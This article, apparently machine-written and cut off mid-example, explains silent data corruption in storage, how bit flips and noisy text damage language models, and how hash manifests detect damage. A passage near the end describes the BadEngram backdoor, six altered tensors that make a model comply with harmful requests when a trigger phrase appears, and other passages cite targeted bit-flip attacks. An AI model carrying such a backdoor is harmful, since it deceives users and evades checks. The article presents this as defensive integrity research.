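# Detecting silent corruption in AI training data and model weights with methods from storage systems

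## What silent corruption is and how it was measured in disks

Silent corruption is a change in data that no part of the computer reports as an error. The file opens and has the right length, but some of its content differs from what somebody meant to store. Storage engineers have known about this problem in disks for decades and have standard methods for dealing with it. They store a short check value beside each piece of data, record where the piece belongs, reread everything from time to time, and keep enough redundancy to rebuild any damaged data.

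Those methods are natural to try on the files behind a large language model, because developers often keep these files for years and need to know whether they are still intact. The files hold two large bodies of data, the training corpus and a series of checkpoints. The training corpus is the text from which the model learns, which developers split into many files called shards so that many machines can read it at once. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one step of training. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that make up most of the model, and training adjusts them a little at every step. A checkpoint usually also includes the state of the optimizer, the program that makes these adjustments. This state usually consists of running figures for each weight, and without it a run cannot resume exactly where it stopped.

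Damage to such files is hard to see. If a weight changes from 0.013 to 0.017, the new value is as plausible as the old one, and if one character changes in the corpus, few people will ever read the paragraph that contains it.

### Errors that a drive reports and errors that it does not

Some disk damage triggers an error when the data is read, so it is not silent. A disk stores data in sectors, traditionally of 512 bytes, and adds an error-correcting code to each. The code consists of extra bits that let the drive detect and repair small damage. When a scratch or a flaw in the medium damages a sector beyond what the code can repair, the drive returns an error to any program that tries to read it. Storage engineers call this a latent sector error because the damage can go unnoticed for months, until a program reads the sector. A latent sector error can destroy data, but the error returned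 by the drive identifies the bad sector, so the software can look for another copy.

Silent corruption in storage occurs when a drive returns wrong data and reports success. The standard field study, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), examined disks in storage systems from NetApp (then Network Appliance), which sells them to businesses. The study distinguishes several causes, which matters because no single check detects them all.

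The simplest cause is a changed bit. When magnetism on a platter weakens or radiation strikes a memory chip, a 0 can become a 1. The drive's error-correcting code repairs or reports most such damage on the medium. It can't catch a bit that flips before the data reach the drive, in an adapter or in the computer's memory, because the drive then receives wrong data and stores them unchanged. MongoDB's *Managing Data Corruption in the Cloud* (2024), which describes how the database company protects its cloud service, gives an example in which a single flipped bit changes a distance sensor's reading from 10 meters to 26, an equally reasonable distance. In binary, the two numbers differ only in the digit worth 16.

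A torn write happens when only part of a block reaches the disk. The block then holds new data at the start and old data at the end, or the reverse.

In a misdirected write, the drive stores good data at the wrong address or even on another disk. This damages two locations, because it overwrites the data at the wrong address and leaves old data at the right one.

A lost write is a write that the drive reports as done but never performs. The old content stays in place, well formed but out of date. One drive model in the NetApp study had this fault. Drives keep recent writes in a fast temporary memory called the write cache, and a computer can command the drive to move them to permanent storage. This model sometimes reported that it had moved them when it had not, and if the power then went off, the data were lost.

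That fault was a bug in firmware, the software inside the drive. Bairavasundaram and colleagues note that drives and their controllers run hundreds of thousands of lines of such code, and that bugs in it can scramble a write, send it to the wrong location, or lose it. In three of the nearline drive models, they also found cases in which the adapter between the disk and the rest of the system, rather than the disk, had corrupted the data.

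The remaining causes lie in the computer itself. Memory can alter data waiting to be written to disk, a processor can miscalculate, and system software can have bugs. If one of these faults corrupts data before the system computes a check value, the check value will match the corrupted data.

### How NetApp's systems found corruption

The study used logs that NetApp's machines send to the company for customer support. It covered 1.53 million disks of 31 models, in tens of thousands of systems at hundreds of customer sites, over 41 months from January 2004. The researchers included only disks shipped after that month, so that they had each disk's complete history. About 358,000 were nearline disks, the cheaper class, which used the SATA interface common in desktop computers. The other 1.17 million were enterprise disks, which used the Fibre Channel interface.

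By definition, the drives did not report these errors, so counting them depended on checks that NetApp's engineers had added. The system wrote 64 extra bytes with every 4-kilobyte block. These bytes held a checksum, which is a short number computed from the block's data that can be recomputed later to see whether the data have changed. They also held the block's identity, meaning the file it belongs to and its position in that file. Enterprise disks had sectors enlarged to 520 bytes, which left eight spare bytes in each of the block's eight sectors. Nearline disks had only ordinary sectors, so the extra bytes went in a ninth sector.

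The third safeguard was parity. The disks worked in groups under a scheme called RAID, in which one disk (or two) holds no data of its own but a combination of the others. In the simplest form, with three data blocks D₁, D₂ and D₃ at the same position on three disks, the parity block is

P = D₁ ⊕ D₂ ⊕ D₃

where ⊕ compares bits: each bit of P is 1 if an odd number of the three data blocks have a 1 there, and 0 otherwise. If the second disk fails, the system recovers its block as D₂ = P ⊕ D₁ ⊕ D₃.

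Bairavasundaram and colleagues sort corruption by the check that finds it. In a checksum mismatch, a block does not match its checksum. Changed bits, torn writes, and misdirected writes that overwrite other data all cause mismatches. Any read of the block reveals the mismatch, and the system can then usually rebuild the block from parity.

In an identity discrepancy, the checksum is correct but the block is the wrong one. Lost and misdirected writes lead to this by leaving old data, with its matching old checksum, at the address they should have updated. Only the file system can detect the discrepancy, because it knows which file occupies which blocks. NetApp's periodic rereading of whole disks could not detect it because it ran at the RAID layer, where the identity has no meaning. The file system's check also misses a stale block that holds an earlier version of the same part of the same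 file, unless the identity includes a version number.

A parity inconsistency occurs when each data block passes its checksum but the blocks together do not yield the stored parity. Possible causes include lost or misdirected writes, faulty memory, processor errors and software bugs. Scrubbing, the periodic rereading of disks, finds these inconsistencies by recomputing the parity. With a single parity disk, though, the system cannot determine which block is wrong, so it keeps the data and rewrites the parity to match. If the actual fault was a lost write to a data disk, this repair treats the stale block as correct and destroys the information needed to recover the new one. A second parity disk gives the system enough information to determine whether the data or the parity is corrupt.

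### How often disks corrupted data

Over the 41 months, the checks found about 400,000 checksum mismatches. At 4 kilobytes a block, that is about 1.6 gigabytes of bad data. The mismatches occurred on only 3,855 of the more than 1.5 million disks. These were 3,088 nearline disks, or 0.86% of the nearline disks, and 767 enterprise disks, or 0.065% of the enterprise disks.

The two rarer classes were identity discrepancies and parity inconsistencies. Identity discrepancies appeared on 365 disks, or about one in 4,200. Bairavasundaram and colleagues report that, over the first 17 months of a disk's service, parity inconsistencies affected 4.4 times fewer nearline disks than checksum mismatches did, and about 3.5 times fewer enterprise disks. They assumed that the parity disk was the faulty one in each case, but this should not distort the totals much because disks in one group are usually of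 the same model and age.

Latent sector errors were far more common. Bairavasundaram, Goodson, Pasupathy and Schindler had measured them in *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (2007), which used the same NetApp data set, so the rates can be compared.

| Share of disks affected | Nearline | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Latent sector error, per year | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Checksum mismatch, per year | 0.466% | 0.042% |
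| Latent sector error, up to 41 months | 13.7% | 2.6% |
| Checksum mismatch, up to 41 months | 0.86% | 0.065% |

The 2008 paper describes latent sector errors as about an order of magnitude more common than silent corruption, but the ratio in its yearly figures is roughly 20 for nearline disks and 33 for enterprise disks. Silent corruption is still more dangerous in a system without checksums, because software detects a latent sector error as soon as it reads the sector but may never detect silent corruption.

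Latent sector errors and checksum mismatches also behave differently enough to suggest different origins. Latent sector errors were more likely on larger disks, and became more likely as nearline disks aged. Checksum mismatches showed no clear link to disk size. Their rate stayed fairly constant with age on nearline disks, while on enterprise disks the chance of a first mismatch fell after six to nine months and then levelled off. The nearline model with the most latent sector errors had the fewest checksum mismatches. The two faults were still weakly correlated. An enterprise disk with a checksum mismatch was about 2.2 times as likely to have a latent sector error as the average enterprise disk, and a nearline disk with a mismatch was 1.4 times as likely as the average nearline disk. A drive's reported errors are therefore a poor predictor of how much silent corruption it causes.

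The yearly rates can be used to roughly estimate the risk to a corpus stored on 100 disks. If disks developed checksum mismatches independently, the chance of at least one of 100 nearline disks developing a mismatch within a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00466)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 100 enterprise disks, it would be about 4%.

Mismatches clustered on particular disks rather than occurring independently, which may be the study's most useful finding for planning a defence. Affected disks had a median of 3 mismatches and a mean of 104, and one drive had 33,000. The worst 1% of affected disks, around forty drives, produced more than half of all mismatches. A nearline disk had a 0.66% chance of developing a mismatch in its first 17 months, but once it had one, the chance of more was about 60%. The share of nearline disks affected in 17 months ranged from 0.27% to 3.5%, depending on the model.

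Mismatches also clustered together. Among disks with two to ten mismatches, more than half of the corrupt blocks on nearline disks and more than 40% on enterprise disks were directly next to another corrupt block. Among disks with at least two mismatches, the average run was 3.4 consecutive blocks, and 0.7% of these disks had runs of a thousand. A 4-kilobyte block holds 2,048 weights at two bytes each, so a run of a thousand corrupt blocks in a checkpoint would corrupt about two million neighbouring weights. Latent sector errors clustered more loosely, within about 10 megabytes. Bairavasundaram and colleagues suggest that these errors are more spread out because a scratch can cross several tracks of the disk, whereas adjacent blocks may have been corrupted together when the system wrote them in a single operation.

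Mismatches also clustered in time. Most were detected within a minute of another one, partly because scrubbing reads neighbouring blocks in quick succession. To remove that effect, the researchers counted mismatches per disk in two-week windows. Counts from windows up to ten months apart were still strongly correlated.

Corruption also clustered across disks. In one system, 92 disks developed mismatches. If mismatches occurred independently on each disk, the probability of this would be below 10⁻¹², so a shared part, such as a faulty adapter or shelf controller, is the more likely cause. Two copies of a checkpoint behind the same controller therefore give less protection than they appear to. Clustering also makes the real chance that a given set of disks suffers any corruption lower than the 37% above, which assumes independent disks, but the damage is larger when corruption does occur.

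These figures count only the corruption that the checks detected. Scrubbing found about half of the mismatches on nearline disks and nearly three quarters of those on enterprise disks, but the researchers could not confirm that every disk was scrubbed. Customers chose whether to send logs, and disks were no longer tracked after they left service. The nearline rate includes any corruption the adapters introduced. The figures exclude data corrupted in memory before the system computed the checksum and parity, because such data pass every check.

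### Newer evidence from flash drives and cloud storage

The disks in the study date from 2004 to 2007, so the rates may no longer hold. Much data is now stored on flash drives, also called solid-state drives, which have no moving parts and a lot of firmware. Bairavasundaram and colleagues received a Test of Time Award for the study in 2022 from FAST, the storage conference that published it.

The closest newer counterpart, also from NetApp, is *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues, 2020), which followed almost 1.4 million flash drives over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. It examined why drives had to be replaced and did not count checksum mismatches. One recorded reason was a suspected lost, misplaced or otherwise corrupted write, which accounted for 13.54% of replacements and affected 0.023% of drives a year. The system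 detected such writes using a signature stored with each block, and here the signature did include a version number.

This 0.023% a year differs too much in what it counts from the older study's 365 disks with identity discrepancies, 0.024% over the whole 41 months, to show that flash is worse. NetApp replaced a flash drive for this reason only if several such errors occurred on it and none on any other drive, so the flash figure excludes drives with a single lost write. The figure may also be inflated, because the category includes corrupted writes of any kind, and Maneas and colleagues warn that other layers of the system may have caused the errors. It does show that the fault still occurs in flash drives.

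Firmware appears to matter as much as it did in 2008. In a shorter account, Maneas and colleagues report that in some drive families, drives with the earliest firmware versions were replaced at around ten times the rate of those with later versions. 70% of drives stayed on the same version throughout. Failures still came in groups. When a RAID group lost more than one drive, 46% of the replacements after the first came within a day of the previous one. The replacement figures cover all causes, so they are only indirect evidence about corruption.

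Many flash drives report uncorrectable errors, the flash equivalent of latent sector errors. In *Flash Reliability in Production*, Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant (2016) studied drives in Google's data centers and found that between 20% and 63% of them, depending on the model, had at least one uncorrectable error in their first four years. Flash drives needed replacement less often than hard disks but had more of these errors, so a low replacement rate is not evidence that the data on a drive are intact.

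Operators of cloud databases see corruption regularly but seldom publish rates. MongoDB runs nearly half a million virtual machines and considers silent corruption statistically inevitable at that size, but doesn't say how often it occurs. In 2022, Google engineer Bacon reported in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that the company's Spanner database, which holds several exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), detected or prevented silent corruption from faulty hardware several times a week.

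Bacon attributes these events to processors and largely rules out disks. Disks and networks at Google already have checksums in both hardware and software, software bugs tend to recur on many machines, and the remaining errors nearly always come from a single processor core or a small group of cores. The argument holds for a company that checks everything it stores. Drives there may still corrupt data, but the checks now catch it, so the conclusion does not extend to someone who copies checkpoints to an ordinary file system without checksums.

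Chip engineers use the similar term "silent data corruption" for a different problem, in which a processor produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. A clearer name for this is a silent computation error. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) reports that the data-management company spent more than a year tracing one such error to a single instruction on one cloud machine. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, describes these errors at ByteDance as a critical obstacle to reliable training of language models.

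### From disks to corpora and weights

Each storage fault has a plausible counterpart in the files of an AI model. The pairings below are analogies based on how the faults work. Zheng and colleagues encountered wrong arithmetic in production, but none of the studies above looked for the other counterparts in training data or weights.

| Fault in storage | Counterpart in a corpus or checkpoint | What one could compare against |
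|---|---|---|
| Latent sector error | A shard or checkpoint file that fails to load | Nothing needed to detect it; another copy to repair it |
| Changed bits | A wrong character in a shard, a wrong value among the weights | A checksum from when the file was right |
| Torn write | A checkpoint cut short by a crash, or one with some files from the new step and some from the old | A list of every file with its size and checksum |
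| Misdirected write | An intact shard under another shard's name, or a checkpoint with the wrong step number | A record of which content belongs under which name |
| Lost write | A save that reported success and left the previous checkpoint in place | The step that the checkpoint should have reached |
| Parity inconsistency | Copies of the same weights that differ although each matches its own checksum | A third copy, or a record made before the copies diverged |
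| Miscalculation before the checksum | Wrong arithmetic in training, saved correctly into the weights | A second run of the same calculation |
| Wrong data from the start (no check at the disk applies) | Content errors: false labels, faulty filtering, examples that an attacker planted | No stored value; perhaps the source, or human judgment |

Comparing data against a correct value gets harder further down the right-hand column. A checksum works because it was computed while the data were still correct, and an identity check works because the file system keeps a separate record of what belongs at each address. A planted document is already wrong when it arrives, so it receives a valid checksum and each later scrub confirms only that it has not changed. Applying storage methods to any kind of damage in a corpus or checkpoint therefore requires identifying a correct value to compare against.

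## What undetected damage does to a trained model

One wrong bit in a model's weights can cause anything from no measurable harm to complete failure, depending mostly on the bit's position in the number.

### One wrong bit in one weight

Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven hold the fraction, which fills in the detail. With sign s, exponent e (0 to 255) and fraction f (0 to 127), the value is

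(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

except that e = 0 is reserved for zero and very tiny numbers, and e = 255 for infinity and "not a number". The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction is 0. Flipping a single bit gives:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
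| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Nearly all weights in a typical model lie between −2 and 2, and in the bfloat16 format any such weight has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping any of the other fifteen bits leaves the weight inside that range. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or turns it into infinity or "not a number" if its size was 1 or more. A random flip therefore has a one in sixteen chance of producing an absurd weight, which then corrupts every sum that includes it.

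Other formats limit the damage. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Quantized models store each weight as a small integer, often of 8 bits, and multiply it by a scale that many weights share. A flip in the integer can't push the weight outside the range the format allows. As expected, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

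### Measured effects of damaged weights

In 2024, engineers at Meta proposed the parameter vulnerability factor as a standard measure. Jiao, Lin and colleagues define it in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* as the probability that corruption in a given parameter makes the model's output wrong. To estimate it, they corrupt the parameter at random, run the model on test data, and repeat this N times. If the corruption makes a correct output incorrect in D of the runs, the factor is D/N.

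In an open-source recommendation model, one random bit flip in the layers nearest the output caused wrong outputs 0.4% of the time. With 128 flips, the rate was 40% in those layers and 10% in the layers nearest the input. In three of Meta's production models, flips in the top exponent bits of the dense layers caused wrong outputs over 20% of the time on average, and close to 100% in some cases. The embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each possible input item, were much less sensitive. Meta attributes this to sparsity, since a damaged row has no effect until an input uses it.

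A physical memory fault can do the same damage. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in an Nvidia graphics card's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory. In the worst of 50 attempts, a single flip in a top exponent bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. A flip in a fraction bit lowered it to 80.24% at worst. The card's error correction was off. Turning it on can stop the attack but slows the card by 3% to 10%.

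Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in the float16 weights of three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, and tested the models on 13 tasks. When the flip was present from the start of the prompt, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.3% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, which asks for short programs. A multiple-choice answer depends on one generated token (a word or piece of a word), while an error in any of several hundred tokens can make a program fail.

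These averages understate the damage a bad flip in a checkpoint would do, because Huang and colleagues drew new random flips for every question, while a flip in a stored file is the same for every question and user. The damage also seems to depend on which bit flips. When the researchers tested individual bit positions, using intermediate results instead of weights, flipping the top exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. Most single flips in a checkpoint would probably change no score, and a few would ruin the model.

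Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were less affected. On one test, a weight flip lowered such a model's score by 0.7 points and its dense counterpart's by 1.4.

Damage grows with the number of bit flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 0.407 after 500 flips and 0.153 after 5,000. After 5,000 flips, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had almost stopped working, with an accuracy of 0.048, while a 70-billion-parameter model still reached 0.584. The paper attributes the difference to the larger model's redundancy, but the density of flips must also matter, since 5,000 flips hit about one weight in 300,000 in the small model and one in 14 million in the large one. Large models don't have this advantage in storage, because a file 47 times as big has 47 times as many places for damage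 to occur.

Quantized weights usually withstand random bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small 8-bit model, OPT-125M, in which each eligible bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. The trials measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is in effect guessing among, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed near its normal value in most trials, but it went above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut the score of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. That model has about 64 billion bits, so random flips would be very unlikely to hit those three.

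All these experiments flipped individual bits, whereas disks often corrupt whole blocks. Judging by the number format, if random bytes overwrote a 4-kilobyte block of bfloat16 weights, about half of its 2,048 weights would have a 1 in the top exponent bit, and many of those would have enormous values. The model would almost certainly fail at once. A lost write would instead leave 2,048 plausible weights from an earlier checkpoint, so the model would probably work almost normally, and a scan for absurd values would not find the fault.

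A bit flipped in memory while a model is answering questions is corrected when the weights are reloaded, but a bit flipped in the weight file is loaded every time. A fault during training can also corrupt the next checkpoint before the checkpoint's checksum is computed.

### Random damage in training text

A model can tolerate far more random damage in its training text than in its weights. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size on 8 billion tokens of web text after adding random tokens. Loss on clean text, a measure of next-token prediction error, rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

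In their explanation, Ru and colleagues assume that gibberish and real text never share a context, so what a model learns about continuing gibberish has little effect on its predictions for ordinary sentences. This assumption fits a shard that has turned entirely to garbage better than it fits a single wrong character in an otherwise correct sentence.

Small errors can also disturb text more than they seem to. Models read tokens instead of letters, and *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that changing one character can make the tokenizer split the surrounding word into different tokens, which disturbs the sequence far more than dropping a whole word. The paper measured this effect on text given to trained models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

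The choice of test matters as well. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens. Their ordinary 1-billion-parameter models gave these results on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage:

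| Random sequences in training | PIQA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 113.7 |
| 5% | 62.6% | 130.0 |
| 10% | 61.7% | 141.8 |
| 15% | 61.6% | 159.7 |

At 5% corruption, PIQA showed almost no damage, although LAMBADA perplexity had already risen by 14%. Part of the harm comes from having less good text, because the random sequences replaced real ones. Guo and colleagues also shuffled tokens within short windows and overwrote spans of 5 to 20 tokens. Their remedy, a brief first stage of training on synthetic sequences, lowered the loss in both cases and helped most with shuffling.

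Some noise can make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. None of their runs on clean text diverged. When they inserted random tokens drawn from a set of five, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise. Deeper models were more vulnerable, and inserting random tokens did more harm than overwriting existing ones. Ru and colleagues saw no such failures, but they used a small model and drew their noise from the full vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues found much less harmful. The models that diverged lacked a common stabilizing step in the attention layers, so the rates may not apply to models that have it.

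Real corpora contain damage of this kind, mostly from processing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of old Polish text, nearly all of it from scanned pages. Simple character checks flagged 1.83% of the scanned words and 0.26% of the words in carefully transcribed books. The difference, about 1.57%, is an estimate of the true rate. After reading a sample by hand, the researchers judged collapsed page layout, which can scramble the order of the text, much worse than scattered wrong letters. Training on damaged text can also help a model handle damaged input. In *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025), models trained on heavily garbled verses did worse on clean text but lost less accuracy when the test text was garbled.

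Disks alone would rarely cause this much damage. One percent of a 10-terabyte corpus is 100 gigabytes, about sixty times all the bad data in the NetApp disk study. Random disk damage to text should have no measurable effect on a model's average performance. The damage could still destroy the only document that states some fact, or corrupt an index that marks where documents begin, which would cut many of them in the wrong place. None of these experiments measured the effect of truncated documents. Results for random damage also don't apply to poisoning, where a small number of chosen documents can be enough to affect a model.

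### Whether an evaluation would reveal the damage

Developers routinely test their models, so one might hope that a benchmark would expose a damaged checkpoint. It would expose a ruined one. For smaller damage, chance gets in the way. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop from 80% to 79% means very little.

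Asking the same questions before and after is much more sensitive, because most answers stay the same and differences in difficulty between questions no longer matter. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions whose result changed. If the model is no worse, each change is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers change, 15 for the worse and 5 for the better. The score falls by the same one point as before, but if the model were no worse, 15 or more of the 20 changes would be for the worse only about 2% of the time.

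The number of questions needed depends on the drop δ and the share p of answers that change. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the power formula that Kübler and colleagues give leads to

N ≈ 6.2 × p / δ²

For separate question sets, 0.32 replaces p when accuracy is near 80%. With p = 2%, this gives:

| True drop in accuracy | Separate questions, per model | Same questions |
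|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.3 points | 220,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2 million | 124,000 |

Kübler and colleagues used this method to detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 questions, after a change that made it cheaper to run. But a model's answers can change even if its weights stay the same. Repeating the same test on a smaller model changed the result on 1.3% of questions, and switching the software or hardware changed up to 2.8%. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change which answer the model picks when two score almost equally. A few changed answers therefore don't prove corruption. A checksum of the file avoids this problem because it doesn't involve running the model.

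A model can also keep most of its accuracy while its answers show obvious damage. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) examines single-bit flips that search methods selected in Llama-2-7B. With one method, at least 14 of 64 flips made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. With another, 61 of 64 flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, yet only one cut accuracy by half. Measuring perplexity on a fixed text and checking for repeated answers would have caught many flips that an accuracy threshold missed.

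Damage to rare behaviours is even harder to detect, because a test must trigger them, for instance by using the unusual word whose embedding row is damaged. If damage affects one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical prompts has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. A test of 20,000 would include about two, and the resulting errors would be hard to distinguish from the roughly 260 answers that change between runs of the same model.

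## Recording what the data and weights should be

A benchmark can miss small damage to a checkpoint, but a comparison with a value recorded while the file was still right will find it. Someone has to make that record in advance, in five steps:

1. While a shard or checkpoint is still in the memory of the program that produced it, compute a cryptographic hash of it, such as SHA-256 or BLAKE3.
2. Hash in units small enough to fetch again or replace, such as one corpus shard or one tensor. A tensor is a named block of weights, for instance one matrix in one layer.
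3. Write the hashes into a manifest, a list of every file with its size, hash and role.
4. Read the stored files back and compare them with the manifest.
5. Sign the manifest, and keep a copy where nobody who can change the data can also change the record.

### How long the checksum should be

A k-bit checksum has 2ᵏ possible values, so a block that damage has made effectively random has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of still matching its old checksum. For 32 bits, that is about one in 4.3 billion. The NetApp disk study counted about 400,000 corrupt blocks. If the damage in all of them had been random, a 32-bit checksum would have missed an average of 400,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.0001 blocks, so 32 bits are plenty for detecting accidental damage.

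CRC32C, a 32-bit check common in storage and networks, does better than this on small damage. It catches any change to a single bit and any burst of damage that fits within 32 consecutive bits.

Hashes that serve as identifiers need to be longer. To remove duplicates from a corpus, a program can keep one hash per document and treat two documents with equal hashes as the same document. Any pair of documents can then collide, and n documents form about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of accidental collisions is

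n² / 2ᵏ⁺¹

For 10 billion documents this gives:

| Length of hash | Expected colliding pairs |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 12 billion |
| 64 bits | 2.7 |
| 128 bits | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 256 bits | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |

With 64-bit hashes, a deduplication program would wrongly delete about three documents out of 10 billion, which hardly matters for training. Collisions matter more in a storage system that uses the hash to decide which file to return, because it would sometimes return the wrong one. Accidental collisions stop being a concern at 128 bits, and the reason to use 256 is to guard against someone deliberately creating two files with the same hash.

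### Choosing between fast and secure hashes

CRC32C offers no protection against someone who alters a file on purpose. It is almost linear: for three messages of equal length,

CRC(a ⊕ b ⊕ c) = CRC(a) ⊕ CRC(b) ⊕ CRC(c)

so an attacker can change a file and then solve for four further bytes that restore the old value. Fast hashes such as XXH3 scatter accidental changes well, but their designers don't promise resistance to attack. Any 64-bit hash is also simply too short. After about 2³² tries an attacker can expect to find two inputs with the same value, and an ordinary computer can do that in minutes. With 256 bits the same search takes about 2¹²⁸ tries. A machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need some ten trillion years.

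Security costs time. The speeds below are rough figures for one core of a modern processor, and they vary a good deal between models.

| Function | Bits | Speed | Time for 100 GB | Deliberate collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC32C | 32 | 10–30 GB/s | 3–10 seconds | Easy |
| XXH3 | 64 or 128 | 10–30 GB/s | 3–10 seconds | No protection promised |
| BLAKE3 | 256 | 2–7 GB/s | 15–50 seconds | No practical method known |
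| SHA-256, with special processor instructions | 256 | 1.5–2 GB/s | About 1 minute | No practical method known |
| SHA-256, without them | 256 | 0.3–0.5 GB/s | 3–6 minutes | No practical method known |

Sources disagree on whether this is too slow for large models. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that hashing on CPUs delays deployment and should move to GPUs. They estimate that SHA-256 takes several minutes on a 100 GB model. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The gap between the two estimates is about the same as the speed difference between CPUs without and with SHA instructions.

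The estimate of 50 to 100 hours is also for processing the models one at a time. With 32 cores working on different files, the job would take two to three hours if the storage could deliver 45 to 90 GB/s. Few systems can, so drive speed would often be the limit. A single hard disk reads at roughly 0.25 GB/s, and even the slowest function in the table can process data that fast.

Graphics processors have a clearer advantage when the weights are already in their memory. Spoczynski and Melara aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but moving a gigabyte onto the card takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 GB/s they cite for the connection between computer and card. Their target is therefore realistic only for data already on the card, such as the weights of a model in training.

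SHA-256 is a sensible default for a manifest because nearly every computer has a tool that computes it. BLAKE3 can help with a very large file because it splits the file into small pieces that many cores can hash at once, while SHA-256 must process it from start to end. CRC32C and XXH3 are useful for frequent checks inside a pipeline, where the only concern is accidental damage.

### What belongs in the manifest

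The manifest should cover everything that affects the result when someone loads the files. For a checkpoint, this includes the weights, optimizer state, configuration and tokenizer files. For a corpus, it includes the shards and any document index. Each entry needs a name, a size, a hash and the name of the hash function, so that a later reader can recompute the hash.

Verifying only part of a model can miss an attack. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The model includes a large table of stored values and a small set of weights that feed those values into the rest of the network. They changed only that small set, six tensors holding 0.019% of the parameters. On one set of harmful requests, the altered model complied 47.8% of the time when the prompt contained a secret trigger phrase and 0.9% of the time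 without it. Verifying only the main network or only the table would have missed the change. The researchers then made a signed manifest of every file in the original checkpoint. Their checking program accepted the original, rejected the altered copy, and named exactly the six changed tensors. It also rejects checkpoints with missing or additional files.

Hashing smaller units locates corruption more precisely but requires storing more hashes. One hash for a whole checkpoint shows that something changed but not where, so repairing a single bad block means fetching the whole checkpoint again. A 70-billion-parameter model typically has about 700 tensors, and at 32 bytes each their hashes take up only 23 kilobytes. A 10-terabyte corpus in one-gigabyte shards needs 10,000 hashes. One hash for every megabyte of that corpus would take up 320 megabytes, which is still manageable, but one for each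 of 10 billion documents would take up 320 gigabytes.

The program that saves a checkpoint should write the manifest only after all the files it lists are in place. A crash halfway through then leaves files without a manifest, which shows that the save is incomplete. A lost write is also detectable, because the old file won't match the hash in the new manifest. Hashes alone don't prevent somebody from loading the wrong checkpoint if it is intact and has its own valid manifest.

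### Building a Merkle tree

A list of hashes grows with the number of units. A Merkle tree condenses the list into a single value called the root. A program hashes each unit to get the leaves. It then hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value remains.

The example below has four tensors and uses a function that is easy to follow by hand but useless in practice. The function combines a left value a and a right value b into the last two digits of 3a + 7b. In the damaged copy, the feed-forward tensor has changed, which changes its hash from 88 to 31.

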